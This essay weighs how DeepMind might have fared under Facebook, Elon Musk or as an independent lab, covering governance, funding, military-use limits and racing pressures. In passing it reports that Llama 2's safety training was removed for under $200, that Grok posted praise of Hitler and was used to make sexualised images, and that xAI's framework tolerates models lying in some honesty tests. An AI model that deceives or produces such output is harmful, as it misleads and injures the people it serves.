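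However, Meta cannot withdraw weights once people have copied them, and the safety training in them is easy to undo. In 2023, researchers removed most of it from a Llama 2 model for less than $200. Greater openness at DeepMind would have added little risk until language models became powerful in the 2020s, because nobody could have done much harm with a program that played *Breakout*, or even with AlphaGo.

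### Facebook and Google on the five measures

The confidence figures below are rough judgements of how likely each comparison is to be right.

| Measure | DeepMind under Facebook, compared with Google | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Binding limits on use | Weaker from the first day | High (about 85%) |
| Support for safety research | Somewhat less, mainly after the first few years | Moderate (about 65%) |
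| Caution about release | Less, with more code and weights made public | Moderate (about 60%) |
| Who can overrule the lab | Zuckerberg, sooner and with less negotiation | Fairly high (about 75%) |
| Racing effect | Probably similar | Low (about 50%) |

Weaker limits would not necessarily have led to worse uses. Google's promise against military work weakened over time partly because Google sells cloud computing to governments. Facebook sold advertising rather than cloud computing, so DeepMind's work might have stayed out of military hands for a decade even without a promise. Meta's rules for Llama forbade military use until November 2024, when Meta made an exception for the United States and its contractors, three months before Google removed its ban on weapons. In 2025 Meta agreed to develop military headsets with Anduril, a defence company that Palmer Luckey had founded after leaving Facebook.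 In the early years, Facebook would more likely have misused DeepMind's work to make people spend more time on Facebook, which Google's promise did not cover either.

The estimate for safety research would be lower if Legg had left early and higher if he had stayed. Facebook could afford a safety team, and Zuckerberg would have had little reason to refuse one to a founder he wanted to keep. Trouble would have come once the bonuses had been paid and the founders wanted something larger, as they did in Project Mario. Google spent six years discussing that, but Facebook had already dismissed a simpler version in 2013, so the founders would probably have concluded by about 2018 that they had to accept Zuckerberg's terms or leave.

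Their leaving could have increased the racing effect. After Acton left Facebook, he put $50 million into Signal, a competing messaging service with stricter privacy. Hassabis, with his bonus and his reputation, could have raised far more for a second DeepMind, which might have been more careful than the first but would still have added another laboratory to the race. Google Brain, whose researchers invented the design behind modern language models in 2017, would also have remained a strong rival. The main effect in the other direction is that Musk might have been less alarmed, because Google would not have had both Brain and DeepMind.

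## Elon Musk's attempt to buy DeepMind and what his ownership would have meant

Google and Facebook wanted DeepMind for its researchers. Musk mainly wanted to keep it away from Google, and he tried to stop the sale in its last weeks. He was the only one of the three who shared the founders' fear of AI, so many people would expect him to have been the safest owner. He later fought for control of one AI laboratory and founded another, which provides a good deal of evidence about whether he would have been.

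### What Musk and Page disagreed about

According to Isaacson, Musk raised the dangers of AI almost obsessively when he stayed at Page's house. He thought that without safeguards machines might replace people or make them extinct. Page replied that this would simply be the next stage of evolution, and that machine consciousness would be worth as much as human consciousness. He called Musk a "specist", someone biased in favour of his own species, and Musk agreed that he was.

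Someone can believe that a conscious machine matters as much as a person and still want safeguards, because the machines that replaced us might not be conscious. Page seems to have gone further. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise et al., 2023) reports that he expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources, with the best winning. An owner content with that outcome has little reason to pay for safeguards against it. But most of this account comes from Musk or from guests at a party, and Page did accept an ethics board as a condition of buying DeepMind.

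The accounts disagree about when and where the quarrel took place.

| Account | The quarrel | The attempt to buy DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Isaacson | Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley, 2013 | End of 2013 |
| Metz and colleagues | Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley, July 2015 | Not described |
| Mallaby | A castle in Tarrytown, New York | Early 2014 |
| Musk's testimony | A meeting with Page in 2015 | Not described |

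Musk gave his version under oath on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist.'"

If Page first used the insult in 2015, it cannot explain why Musk tried to stop a sale that closed in January 2014. The argument that ended the friendship seems more likely to have happened in 2015. Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two of the party's guests, write that Musk and Page stopped speaking soon afterwards. Google also invested heavily in SpaceX in January 2015, which would be odd if the two men had already fallen out. They probably had the same argument several times, and people later remembered these occasions as one. Musk's motive in 2013 would then have been distrust that had built up over many evenings.

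### The call from the closet

According to Metz and colleagues, both Google and Facebook were trying to buy DeepMind by the end of 2012. Musk heard of Google's plan about a year later. At a party in Los Angeles, he and Nosek spent an hour in an upstairs closet on Skype with Hassabis. Musk told him, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry."

In Mallaby's account, Musk proposed in early 2014 that Tesla or SpaceX absorb DeepMind. Both dates could be right if Musk made the call in December and the proposal in January. A January proposal would have left him about three weeks at most before DeepMind's directors resigned on 24 January.

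Business Insider's *Musk once tried to stop Google's DeepMind acquisition in 2014* (2023) says the attempt never reached DeepMind's board. Nosek was on the board, so at least one director knew about the attempt. The claim probably means that Musk and Nosek never had a firm offer, with a price and proof of funds, for the directors to vote on. Hassabis could have turned Musk down himself, which would also fit the statement in *Book review* that DeepMind rejected Musk's bid.

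No published account gives a price for the bid or mentions any safety terms. The talks may have ended before anyone raised them. Musk may also have thought his ownership was the safeguard. His remark about Page would fit that, since it concerned who should control AI rather than what the controller should be forbidden to do, but it is only one sentence from an hour's conversation. *Book review* adds that other sources disagree about whether Musk or Google promised DeepMind more autonomy.

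DeepMind's ban on military use would have been awkward for SpaceX in particular. Three months after the sale to Google, SpaceX sued the US Air Force for the right to compete to launch military satellites. Launching a satellite is different from putting AI in a weapon, but a company seeking Pentagon contracts would have had a reason to keep the ban narrow.

### Could Musk have paid?

Musk was worth several billion dollars at the end of 2013, nearly all of it in Tesla and SpaceX shares. Tesla had about $850 million in cash, had lost $74 million that year and did not report a full-year profit until 2020. That spring, Tesla had come so close to running out of money that Musk talked to Page about selling it to Google.

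The cash Musk needed depended on how many of DeepMind's shareholders would have kept their shares. The table uses the $650 million that Metz and colleagues say Google offered, and the shareholdings in DeepMind's annual return.

| Who keeps their shares | Part of DeepMind left to buy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Musk alone | 97% | $630 million |
| Musk and Founders Fund | 70% | $452 million |
| Musk, Founders Fund and the three founders | 39% | $252 million |

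A group of rich investors could have raised $252 million. But the founders would have had to turn down a fortune from Google and keep owning a company that still needed money, and Founders Fund would have had to stay in an investment that Thiel thought too expensive. *Book review* doubts that Musk could have raised enough money without Thiel.

Thiel could also have helped by refusing to sell Founders Fund's 27% of DeepMind, which might have left Google with an unwilling partner. Refusing would have been more effective than a few weeks of fundraising. But the fund sold its shares to Google, even though Nosek was a partner at the fund.

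Tesla could have paid for DeepMind entirely in new shares. The stock market valued Tesla at roughly $18 billion, so issuing $650 million in shares would have increased its share count by about 3.5%. In 2016 it similarly used more than $2 billion in shares to buy SolarCity, a struggling solar company that Musk chaired. Shareholders sued, and Musk eventually won. He could evidently get Tesla to make purchases that few other carmakers would consider, but probably not in three weeks. DeepMind's shareholders would also have had to accept Tesla shares instead of Google's money.

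Running DeepMind would have been harder than buying it. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work, estimated for Musk that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computers, and might by then be spending twice that. Tesla lost about $1 billion in 2018, and Musk later said it had come within about a month of bankruptcy while learning to mass-produce the Model 3. Tesla could not have ignored DeepMind's losses in those years as Google could.

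DeepMind also needed computers, which *Book review* gives as Hassabis's main reason for choosing Google. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) later published, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics chips and that DeepMind had rented 5,000 of them for AlphaGo. OpenAI, which Musk was then funding, had 600. Under Musk, DeepMind might have built AlphaGo later or not at all.

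Musk's best chance of buying DeepMind would have come if Google had dropped out, which had a probability of perhaps one in four. Facebook would then have had about a 50% chance of buying the company. If Musk had a one in five chance in the remaining cases, the probability of a sale to him by that route was 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 2.5%. Hassabis might also have changed his mind while Google was still bidding, so 3% is a fair guess overall. Musk was therefore a much less likely owner than Facebook.

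### The fight for control of OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory to counter Google. He told Isaacson that he wanted an AI "not controlled by any one person or corporation". His requests two years later are the best available evidence of how he would have treated DeepMind. OpenAI published many of the relevant emails to discredit his lawsuit, so it had a reason to choose the damaging ones, but the court case has since made many others public.

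By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's leaders, including Musk, agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise money for computers. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and own 50% to 60% of it. Sam Altman, who later became OpenAI's chief executive, testified in 2026 that Musk had first suggested 90%, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial. Altman also said that when the others asked what would happen to this control if Musk died, Musk answered that maybe it should pass to his children.

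#### Four seats out of seven

In an email that September, Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and the other founders would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 or perhaps 16 members. With four of 16 seats he would have 25% of the votes, and he thought that he and the other founders should probably lose if everyone else on the board opposed them.

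Expanding the board would eventually have given Musk less power than Alphabet would have kept under Project Mario, where it was to hold three of nine seats. But each new member would have needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven, that meant six votes, so Musk's four directors could have blocked anyone. He would have kept his majority until his own appointees agreed to end it. New investors would have put pressure on him by wanting seats, but he was also the person most able to do without new investors.

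On 20 September, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote to Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them that he did not want such control, and that their freedom to leave was their greatest power over him. They answered that the negotiation had shown how much control mattered to him, and that once the company was on track to build AGI, the company would matter far more than any individual who left. They shared his fear that Hassabis might create a dictatorship with AGI, but thought it was a poor reason to build a company in which Musk could do the same.

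Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would not fund OpenAI until the two had committed to staying. In their email, they had also questioned Altman's motives, asking why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, so they weren't simply taking his side.

OpenAI could refuse Musk control in 2017 because it was a nonprofit that nobody owned. If DeepMind's founders had sold him their company, he would have controlled it from the first day unless the terms of sale prevented it.

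#### The plan to move OpenAI into Tesla

In January 2018 Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose cars could pay for the research. Musk agreed that only Tesla could hope to compete with Google. OpenAI says he offered a budget of a billion dollars that would grow exponentially. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla. Brockman testified that he worried about the AGI project "being sucked into AutoPilot", Tesla's driver-assistance system, and about Musk's plan to keep the work secret from Tesla's shareholders.

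DeepMind would have faced the same problem sooner. Self-driving cars are a reasonable use for its research, and Tesla started selling cars with Autopilot hardware in 2014. Protein folding would have been much harder to justify to a carmaker that was short of money.

Musk told OpenAI's staff in February 2018 that he was leaving to pursue AGI at Tesla. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, testified that Musk wanted to build AGI very fast because he feared what someone else would do with it. Achiam told him in front of everyone that this was reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Brockman remembered Musk saying that he would not work on safety because catching up was more important, and that there was no point in the sheep worrying about safety if the wolves did not.

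Both witnesses had a lot to lose if Musk won. Achiam's stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million, and Brockman's about $30 billion. But Musk's email of 31 January 2018 supports their claim that he was in a hurry. He wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and needed "immediate and dramatic action". He did not mention safety in the email, so the claim that he set it aside depends on their memories.

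He also gave OpenAI far less than he had promised. Before the launch he told its founders to announce a commitment of $1 billion and said he would cover whatever other donors didn't. He gave about $38 million, which would have covered roughly three weeks of DeepMind's 2019 losses. But Musk has been much more generous to companies he controls. In 2008 he spent most of what remained of his fortune to keep Tesla and SpaceX in business. He would probably have paid DeepMind's bills when he could, but he would also have supervised the company.

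### What Musk did with a laboratory of his own

Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He told Isaacson that xAI would build an AI that cared about understanding the universe, and would therefore probably want to preserve humanity because people are an interesting part of it. This is a weak basis for safety, because a curious machine might keep people in conditions that served its research better than their interests. The idea also gives engineers nothing to test before they release a model.

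xAI started as a public benefit corporation, like Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop, and gave up that status in 2024. It published a draft of its safety framework in February 2025, missed its own deadline for finishing it in May, and released the final version in August. One of the criteria in that version allows release if the model lies in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure.

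In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, posted praise of Hitler after the company changed the chatbot's instructions. xAI released Grok 4 a day later and did not publish a safety report on it until August. Around the end of the year, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children and post them on X, Musk's social network, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. Google had also released a major model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, weeks before it published a safety report, but nothing in Google's record as DeepMind's owner is as bad as the images.

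At the trial in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk and whether xAI has that risk. According to KTVU, he said yes to both. The lawyer then asked if he knew what a safety card was, and Musk answered, "Why a card?" AI companies usually call their safety reports model cards or system cards, so the lawyer's phrase may have confused him. His answer was still surprising, because xAI publishes these reports itself.

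Musk lost the case on 18 May. The jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict. Because the verdict was about timing, it doesn't settle whether fear of Page was his real motive for founding OpenAI. Musk said he would appeal.

By then xAI was part of SpaceX, which had bought it in February 2026. *Book review* finds it strange that someone who warned against big corporations controlling AI merged his own AI company into a trillion-dollar conglomerate. It is less strange given that Musk had proposed something similar for DeepMind in 2014 and for OpenAI in 2018. Even if he and other investors had bought DeepMind as a separate company, he would probably have moved it into Tesla or SpaceX eventually.

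Musk also kept trying to take over laboratories that other people ran. *Altman says 'no thank you' to reported Musk bid for OpenAI* (Clark and Metz, 2025) describes a $97.4 billion offer by a group of investors led by Musk for the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Metz and colleagues write that Musk had an informal rule against investing in any company he did not run, so his investment in DeepMind was an exception.

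### Does a frightened owner make a careful laboratory?

The case for Musk as a safe owner depends on four claims:

1. He sincerely feared that advanced AI could destroy humanity.
2. That fear would have made him slow DeepMind down when its work became dangerous.
3. He would have accepted limits on his own power, in case he was wrong.
4. He would have kept funding the laboratory and paying attention to it.

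Musk's fear looks genuine. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, he asked President Obama for regulation in a private meeting, and earlier that year he gave $10 million to outside research on AI safety. Even after Musk had begun attacking him, Altman said he thought Musk "does really care". Musk's pride was also somewhat wounded. According to *Book review*, he was still bitter a year after DeepMind refused him, and called Hassabis an evil genius because Hassabis had once worked on the computer game *Evil Genius*.

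Whether fear makes someone slow down depends on what they are afraid of. Suppose an owner thinks the chance of catastrophe is *a* if their laboratory builds AGI first and *b* if a rival does. Hurrying raises their laboratory's chance of being first by *d*, but adds *e* to the overall chance of catastrophe because the work is less careful. Hurrying then seems worthwhile to the owner whenever *d* × (*b* − *a*) is greater than *e*.

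An owner who thinks the danger is 30% no matter who wins gains nothing by hurrying. Suppose another owner thinks the danger is 10% if their own laboratory wins and 50% if a rival does. If hurrying improves their chance of winning by 20 percentage points, they should accept up to 8 points of extra danger. The second owner is no less frightened than the first but trusts themselves much more than their rivals.

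Musk was more like the second owner. In February 2016 he wrote to OpenAI that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He told OpenAI to pay whatever it took to hire the best people. Much of his fear was about Hassabis, whom PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* describes as a huge theme of the trial documents. AIChief's *Google's AI architect lived rent free in Elon Musk's head* includes a message that calls slowing Hassabis down the only action sure to do good.

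We can't simply apply this to a DeepMind owned by Musk, because Hassabis would then have been working for him. The two men had liked each other at first, and *Book review* dates Musk's hostility to the refusal of his bid. But Musk would still have had Google Brain to worry about.

Musk's willingness to accept limits is the weakest part of the case. His ideas about the safest arrangement changed with his position. In 2013 he wanted a single leading laboratory, controlled by him rather than Page. In 2015, without DeepMind, he and Altman concluded that many competing systems would be safer than a few corporate ones. By 2017 he wanted a majority stake in the most promising competitor, and in 2018 he wanted to do the work secretly inside Tesla. Each position can be defended, but each gave Musk more influence than he had at the time.

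Musk would also have had little time for DeepMind. Isaacson counted six companies that Musk would be running once he added xAI. During the 2017 talks, Sutskever and Brockman were willing to give Musk more control if he spent more time on OpenAI, but not if he spent less, because they feared he would make decisions without knowing enough. In early 2016 Musk wrote that he was surprised how long researchers were taking to work out how AI could learn concepts, since it didn't "sound super hard". Sutskever had to explain that several other unsolved problems stood in the way. Hassabis would have had many conversations like that with someone who could overrule him.

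### The case for Musk

In 2013 Musk took the risk of human extinction from AI more seriously than Larry Page or Mark Zuckerberg, who could more easily have bought DeepMind. Page thought the fear of being replaced by AI was a prejudice, and Zuckerberg was still calling such warnings irresponsible in 2017. If Legg had asked in 2014 for a team to study how to control advanced AI, Musk would have understood the request at once. In 2024 Musk backed a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed and the governor vetoed. The bill would have applied to his own company, xAI, and could have cost it money, so his support is better evidence of his concern than anything he has said in interviews.

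His defenders can also argue that xAI is a poor guide to how he would have run DeepMind. He started xAI years behind OpenAI, after ChatGPT had set off a commercial race. With DeepMind, he would have owned one of the leading laboratories when nobody was selling chatbots. The race might have started later or in a different form, and an owner who is ahead can wait. Hassabis had wanted a single project with a long lead for this reason.

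This reply answers the evidence from xAI well, but the evidence from OpenAI less well. The fight over control of OpenAI happened five years before ChatGPT. Musk's hurry in 2018 was a response to Google and DeepMind, so some of it might have disappeared if he had owned DeepMind. But his demand for a majority of the shares and the right to appoint most of the first board did not depend on being behind. He made it just after OpenAI's program beat leading players of the video game *Dota 2*, when he was pleased with its progress and called the victory "the triggering event" for the next step.

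### Musk and Google on the five measures

These comparisons assume that Google dropped out and that Musk bought DeepMind with other investors or through Tesla. The confidence figures are rougher than those for Facebook, because nobody knows what terms he would have agreed to.

| Measure | DeepMind under Musk, compared with Google | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Binding limits on use | Weaker, unless the founders had won written terms | Moderate (about 65%) |
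| Support for safety research | More interest at first, but less money by 2018 | Low (about 55%) |
| Caution about release | Similar while DeepMind led, less once a rival caught up | Moderate (about 60%) |
| Who can overrule the lab | Musk personally, and within a few years | High (about 85%) |
| Racing effect | Possibly smaller at first, because Musk would have had less reason to fund a competitor | Low (about 50%) |

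The founders would have had more bargaining power with Musk than with Facebook, at least before the sale. Musk needed Hassabis to turn down a richer buyer, or to choose him over Zuckerberg, and offering a serious ethics board would have been an easy way to persuade Hassabis. Musk had spent an hour warning him about Page, so he could hardly have called such a board unnecessary. If Suleyman had insisted, DeepMind might have joined Musk with stronger written promises than Google gave.

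Keeping him to those promises would have been difficult. Alphabet negotiated with DeepMind's founders for six years before refusing them, whereas Musk broke off talks with OpenAI's founders after about six weeks. DeepMind's founders would probably have had a similar argument with him by 2017 or 2018, when their costs were rising and Tesla was close to bankruptcy. Hassabis could then have accepted Musk's terms or left, and if he had left, many of his researchers would have followed him. Google, with its chips and money, would have been the obvious place to go.

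## Whether DeepMind could have stayed independent

If Google, Facebook and Musk had all failed to buy DeepMind, someone else would have had to fund it. The founders had recently tried to raise enough money to stay independent, but got less than 40% of what they wanted.

### The round that Founders Fund would not lead

DeepMind hoped to raise $65 million in its Series C, a start-up's third large sale of shares to investors. tianpan.co (2026), a detailed summary of Mallaby's book, says Founders Fund had agreed to lead the round. A lead investor usually puts in the most money and negotiates the price the others pay. Then Nosek called Hassabis and Suleyman to say that his partners no longer wanted to lead, and the round collapsed.

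Thiel had found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream. His first investment had been £1.4 million, and DeepMind was now asking investors for about 30 times as much, still without a product. *Book review* calls the second complaint bizarre for 2012, when few people took AGI seriously. But Thiel had liked DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet, and that autumn a neural network from the University of Toronto had won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Large companies started hiring the few people who understood the method, so a start-up would now have to pay more for the same researchers. DeepMind may have seemed too expensive to Thiel because its field was becoming mainstream.

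Suleyman turned to Solina Chau of Horizons Ventures. DeepMind had at first offered her only $2.5 million of the round, but she put in $13.6 million. Founders Fund contributed $9.2 million after all, and the round totaled just over $25 million. Tallinn's fund also took part, according to his comment on the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

tianpan.co places this crisis in late 2013 and gives Hassabis a few months to choose between Google and Facebook. The official record points to an earlier date. Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* lists new shares on 28 March, 16 April and 14 June 2013, and DeepMind reported the appointment of Swanson, who probably represented Horizons, on 19 June. Thiel had lost interest by late 2012, so the round most likely fell apart that winter and closed in the spring. DeepMind would then have had most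 of $25 million in the bank when it negotiated with Google, which fits Hodson's report that it had plenty of cash.

When people asked whether DeepMind's backers would fight for its independence, Suleyman replied that Thiel, Chau and Musk were all billionaires and supported the company. He later admitted this was a bluff. The three had bought shares, but none had promised to fund the next round, or the ten rounds after that. Calling it a bluff is a little hard on Chau, who invested more than five times what DeepMind first offered her. Musk did look for money at the end of 2013, but he wanted it to take over DeepMind.

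Hassabis was tired of raising money. He was already working a second shift from ten at night until four in the morning, and every funding round took him away from research. Page used this in his pitch. He told Hassabis that building computers and an engineering staff like Google's would take most of a career, and asked, "Why don't you take advantage of what I've already created?" Page had a motive to say this, since he was trying to buy the company, but DeepMind's later accounts suggest he was right about the cost.

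### What DeepMind cost

An independent DeepMind would have needed more outside money than its published losses, because nearly all its revenue in these years came from other Alphabet companies. It would have lost most of that income without Google as its owner, so its total costs are a better guide to how much it would have needed.

| Year | Costs | Loss | Outside money needed |
|---|---|---|---|
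| 2013 | About £10 million (estimate) | About £10 million (estimate) | $15 million |
| 2015 | At least £54 million | £54 million | $83 million |
| 2016 | £164 million | £127 million | $222 million |
| 2017 | £334 million | £282 million | $430 million |
| 2018 | About £573 million | £470 million | $765 million |
| 2019 | About £742 million | £477 million | $950 million |

The 2013 estimate assumes 75 employees on $100,000 each, doubled to cover taxes, offices and computers. The loss for 2015 comes from Pulse, and the figures for 2016 and 2017 from Business Insider. Costs for 2018 and 2019 are the loss plus the revenue, and may be a few per cent too high because those losses probably include tax. The last column uses each year's average exchange rate.

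The total from 2015 to 2019 is about $2.4 billion, or nearly $500 million a year. Some of this would not have been cash. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* presumes that the £104.7 million of staff costs in 2016 included pay in shares, and an independent company could have given staff its own shares. But computing might have cost more. In 2016 DeepMind paid a £41.1 million fee for property and computer systems, among other things, and a landlord or cloud company with no stake in its success could have charged more.

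Google covered the gap partly with loans. At the end of 2018 DeepMind owed £1.04 billion due within a year, including an £883 million loan from its owner, according to BNN Bloomberg. Its revenue that year was £103 million. An independent company in that position would have been close to bankruptcy, but DeepMind had a written assurance of support for at least another year. *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (Thomson, 2020) reports that Google then wrote off £1.1 billion in 2019. An ordinary lender would have demanded repayment or taken control. The amount written off was nearly three times the £400 million that several reports give as DeepMind's purchase price.

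An independent DeepMind would not have had to grow so fast. In 2017 OpenAI was doing respected research on roughly $30 million, about a fourteenth of DeepMind's costs. So DeepMind could have needed anywhere from $30 million to $430 million that year, depending on how much of its actual work it gave up. At the lower end, it could not have afforded the computers behind AlphaGo. OpenAI's low spending did not last, since its leaders decided in 2017 that they would eventually need billions of dollars a year.

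### Investors, customers and donors

#### Venture capital

A company that raises money by selling 20% of itself has to persuade investors that it is worth five times the amount raised, including the new money. If DeepMind had done this every year, it would have needed a value of $1.1 billion in 2016, $2.2 billion in 2017 and $4.8 billion in 2019. Some start-ups reached such values in those years, but they usually had customers.

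Selling 20% of the company each year would also have diluted the founders quickly. They owned 31% of DeepMind in 2013. After five such rounds they would have owned about 10% (0.31 × 0.8⁵), and the new investors would have owned 67%. DeepMind would still have been independent of Google, but the founders' shares alone would not have given them control.

tianpan.co describes another difficulty, which is that a venture fund typically has to return its investors' money within about ten years. Founders Fund had put money in by early 2011, so it would have wanted to sell by about 2021. DeepMind reported its first annual profit for 2020, and its customers were still other Alphabet companies.

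Vicarious, a Californian start-up that also wanted to build general intelligence, is one example of what could happen to a laboratory that stayed independent. It raised $40 million in March 2014, two months after the DeepMind sale, from investors who included Musk and Zuckerberg. So a laboratory with no product could raise money at that time. But Vicarious moved into industrial robots, and in 2022 Alphabet bought it for about $100 million and some of its researchers went to DeepMind.

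#### Its own revenue

Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. As a teenager he worked on *Theme Park*, which sold millions of copies. His own studio, Elixir, did much worse. It promised a game that simulated an entire country with a million citizens and thousands of factions, but the game it released after five years had a single city and ten factions. The studio closed in 2005. A successful game could have paid for DeepMind in 2013, when it needed about $15 million a year, but by 2017 DeepMind would have needed a hit on that scale every few weeks.

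DeepMind's health business had useful products but hardly any income. The company provided Streams to its first hospital largely free of charge. Each of England's roughly 150 acute hospital trusts would have had to pay more than £2 million a year to cover DeepMind's costs in 2017. In July 2017 the British data regulator found that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients. DeepMind's legal fees had risen from £144,881 in 2015 to £658,144 in 2016, and Quartz thought the increase was most likely related to the case. An independent company that needed the hospitals' money would have had even more reason to take risks with patients' data.

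The most promising idea may have been the secret team that Hassabis set up inside DeepMind to trade on financial markets. The accounts show no sign that it earned much. As an independent company with $25 million, DeepMind would have needed a 60% return to cover a year of its 2013 costs, and it would have been risking its employees' wages. Managing other people's money would have been safer. A $1 billion fund that charged 2% a year and a fifth of its profits would have earned $50 million in a year when it made 15%, enough to fund a small laboratory.

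DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that the hedge fund High-Flyer founded in 2023 and funded, later showed that trading profits can support advanced AI research. But High-Flyer had first spent years building a successful trading business. Hassabis would have had to do the same with researchers who had joined him to work on AGI, and he was reluctant to spend time even meeting investors.

#### Donors

Donors would have suited DeepMind's aims best because they do not expect a profit. OpenAI, the obvious comparison, received about $130 million in donations after announcing commitments of $1 billion. The $130 million would have paid for less than four months of DeepMind's work in 2017. It would have lasted much longer in 2013, but few rich people then thought of an AI laboratory as a charity. Musk's gift of $10 million for AI safety research in early 2015 was remarkable at the time, and the Future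 of Life Institute, the charity that received it, divided it among dozens of projects.

### The plan to buy their way out

DeepMind's founders seriously tried to find such donors between 2016 and 2018, while they were negotiating Project Mario. They sought $5 billion so they could leave Google, according to Mallaby, and Reid Hoffman promised $1 billion. Alibaba co-founder Joe Tsai turned them down. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) adds that lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind go. Ten people familiar with Hassabis's career at Google told Reuters (2025) that he worked for several years to spin the laboratory off or at least run it independently.

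The new DeepMind was to be a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form common among charities. Such a company has members instead of shareholders, and each member promises to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company fails. DeepMind would have had no shares, so nobody could have bought control of it that way, and its constitution could have stopped it from paying out profits.

The $5 billion would have been hard to raise because investors could not have shared in DeepMind's success through ordinary shares. The founders would have needed gifts, loans or a more complicated arrangement with a second company. Hoffman had promised roughly a third of his fortune. At 2019 costs, his money would have lasted about a year, and the full $5 billion a little over five years.

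If DeepMind had left in 2018 with the full amount, it would therefore have run short of money in about 2023, just as language models were becoming far more expensive. Unless AlphaFold or something else had produced a large income by then, the founders would have been trying to raise another $5 billion while competing with other AI labs.

Hoffman's promise is weak evidence that the founders could have stayed independent in 2013 by asking the right people, because their circumstances had changed by 2017. They had since made AlphaGo, which impressed donors, but Google's computers had made the program possible, so that achievement was partly a result of the sale. OpenAI, which Musk had founded in response to Google's purchase of DeepMind, had also made it normal to discuss giving a billion dollars to an AI laboratory.

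The donors' circumstances had changed as well. Hoffman was already a billionaire in 2013, but mostly in shares of LinkedIn, which he had co-founded and still chaired. Microsoft bought LinkedIn for cash in 2016, and Tsai's company did not sell shares to the public until September 2014. Hoffman had also heard DeepMind's plans at the 2015 safety meeting at SpaceX, after which he also backed OpenAI. According to *Book review*, Hassabis felt that Hoffman and Musk had double-crossed him. Hassabis's willingness to take Hoffman's money a year or two later suggests that few other donors could give as much.

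We also don't know whether Hoffman would have paid the $1 billion. Google's refusal ended the plan before he had to, and OpenAI's experience is a reason to discount such promises.

### How long could it have lasted?

DeepMind could have stayed independent for a while. At a spending rate of about $15 million a year, the money from the Series C would have lasted until late 2014 or early 2015. The Atari results would have helped it raise another round, and Google's interest would have reassured investors that they could sell later.

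DeepMind would have had about a 10% chance of staying independent in early 2014, assuming a one in four chance that Google dropped out, a one in two chance that Facebook then bought the company, and a one in five chance that Musk bought it if Facebook didn't (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8). Staying independent until 2020 would have been much harder, because Facebook was offering to triple researchers' pay and Google or another buyer could have bid again at any time. A one in four chance of lasting that long seems generous, and it would put the overall chance of long-term independence at about 2.5%.

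*Book review* is more hopeful, citing OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that an independent company could have raised enough money, though with difficulty. Both raised enormous sums, but they are the companies that succeeded, and they raised most of it after 2018.

Suleyman's next company suggests that more money might not have kept DeepMind independent. He left Google in 2022 and founded Inflection AI with Hoffman and Karén Simonyan, another former DeepMind researcher. They set it up as a public benefit corporation and raised more than $1.5 billion, far more than DeepMind had in 2013. Inflection lasted about two years as an independent AGI laboratory. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff and paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models.

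### Were independent laboratories safer?

OpenAI was purely a nonprofit until 2019, when it set up a for-profit arm, capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and took $1 billion from Microsoft. The nonprofit's directors kept legal control and owed their duty to its mission, not to the investors. This arrangement is close to what DeepMind's founders wanted from Google.

OpenAI's directors used their power on 17 November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

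Hassabis could cite this to support his view that a board fails in a crisis. OpenAI's directors damaged their own case by explaining so little. But the staff also expected to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and they had jobs available elsewhere. DeepMind's researchers were loyal to Hassabis, and rivals were already calling them. A board that wanted to overrule him would have faced the same threat of staff leaving, whoever had appointed it.

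OpenAI restructured again in October 2025, turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit held about 26% of the new corporation and Microsoft about 27%. The nonprofit kept formal control through its right to appoint the directors, but its share of the company's value was now similar to a large investor's.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, better supports the view that DeepMind could have stayed independent. Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million. It is a public benefit corporation, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of its directors. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars, but neither has a vote or a board seat. Google dropped DeepMind's limits on military use, but Anthropic kept its own and lost government business.

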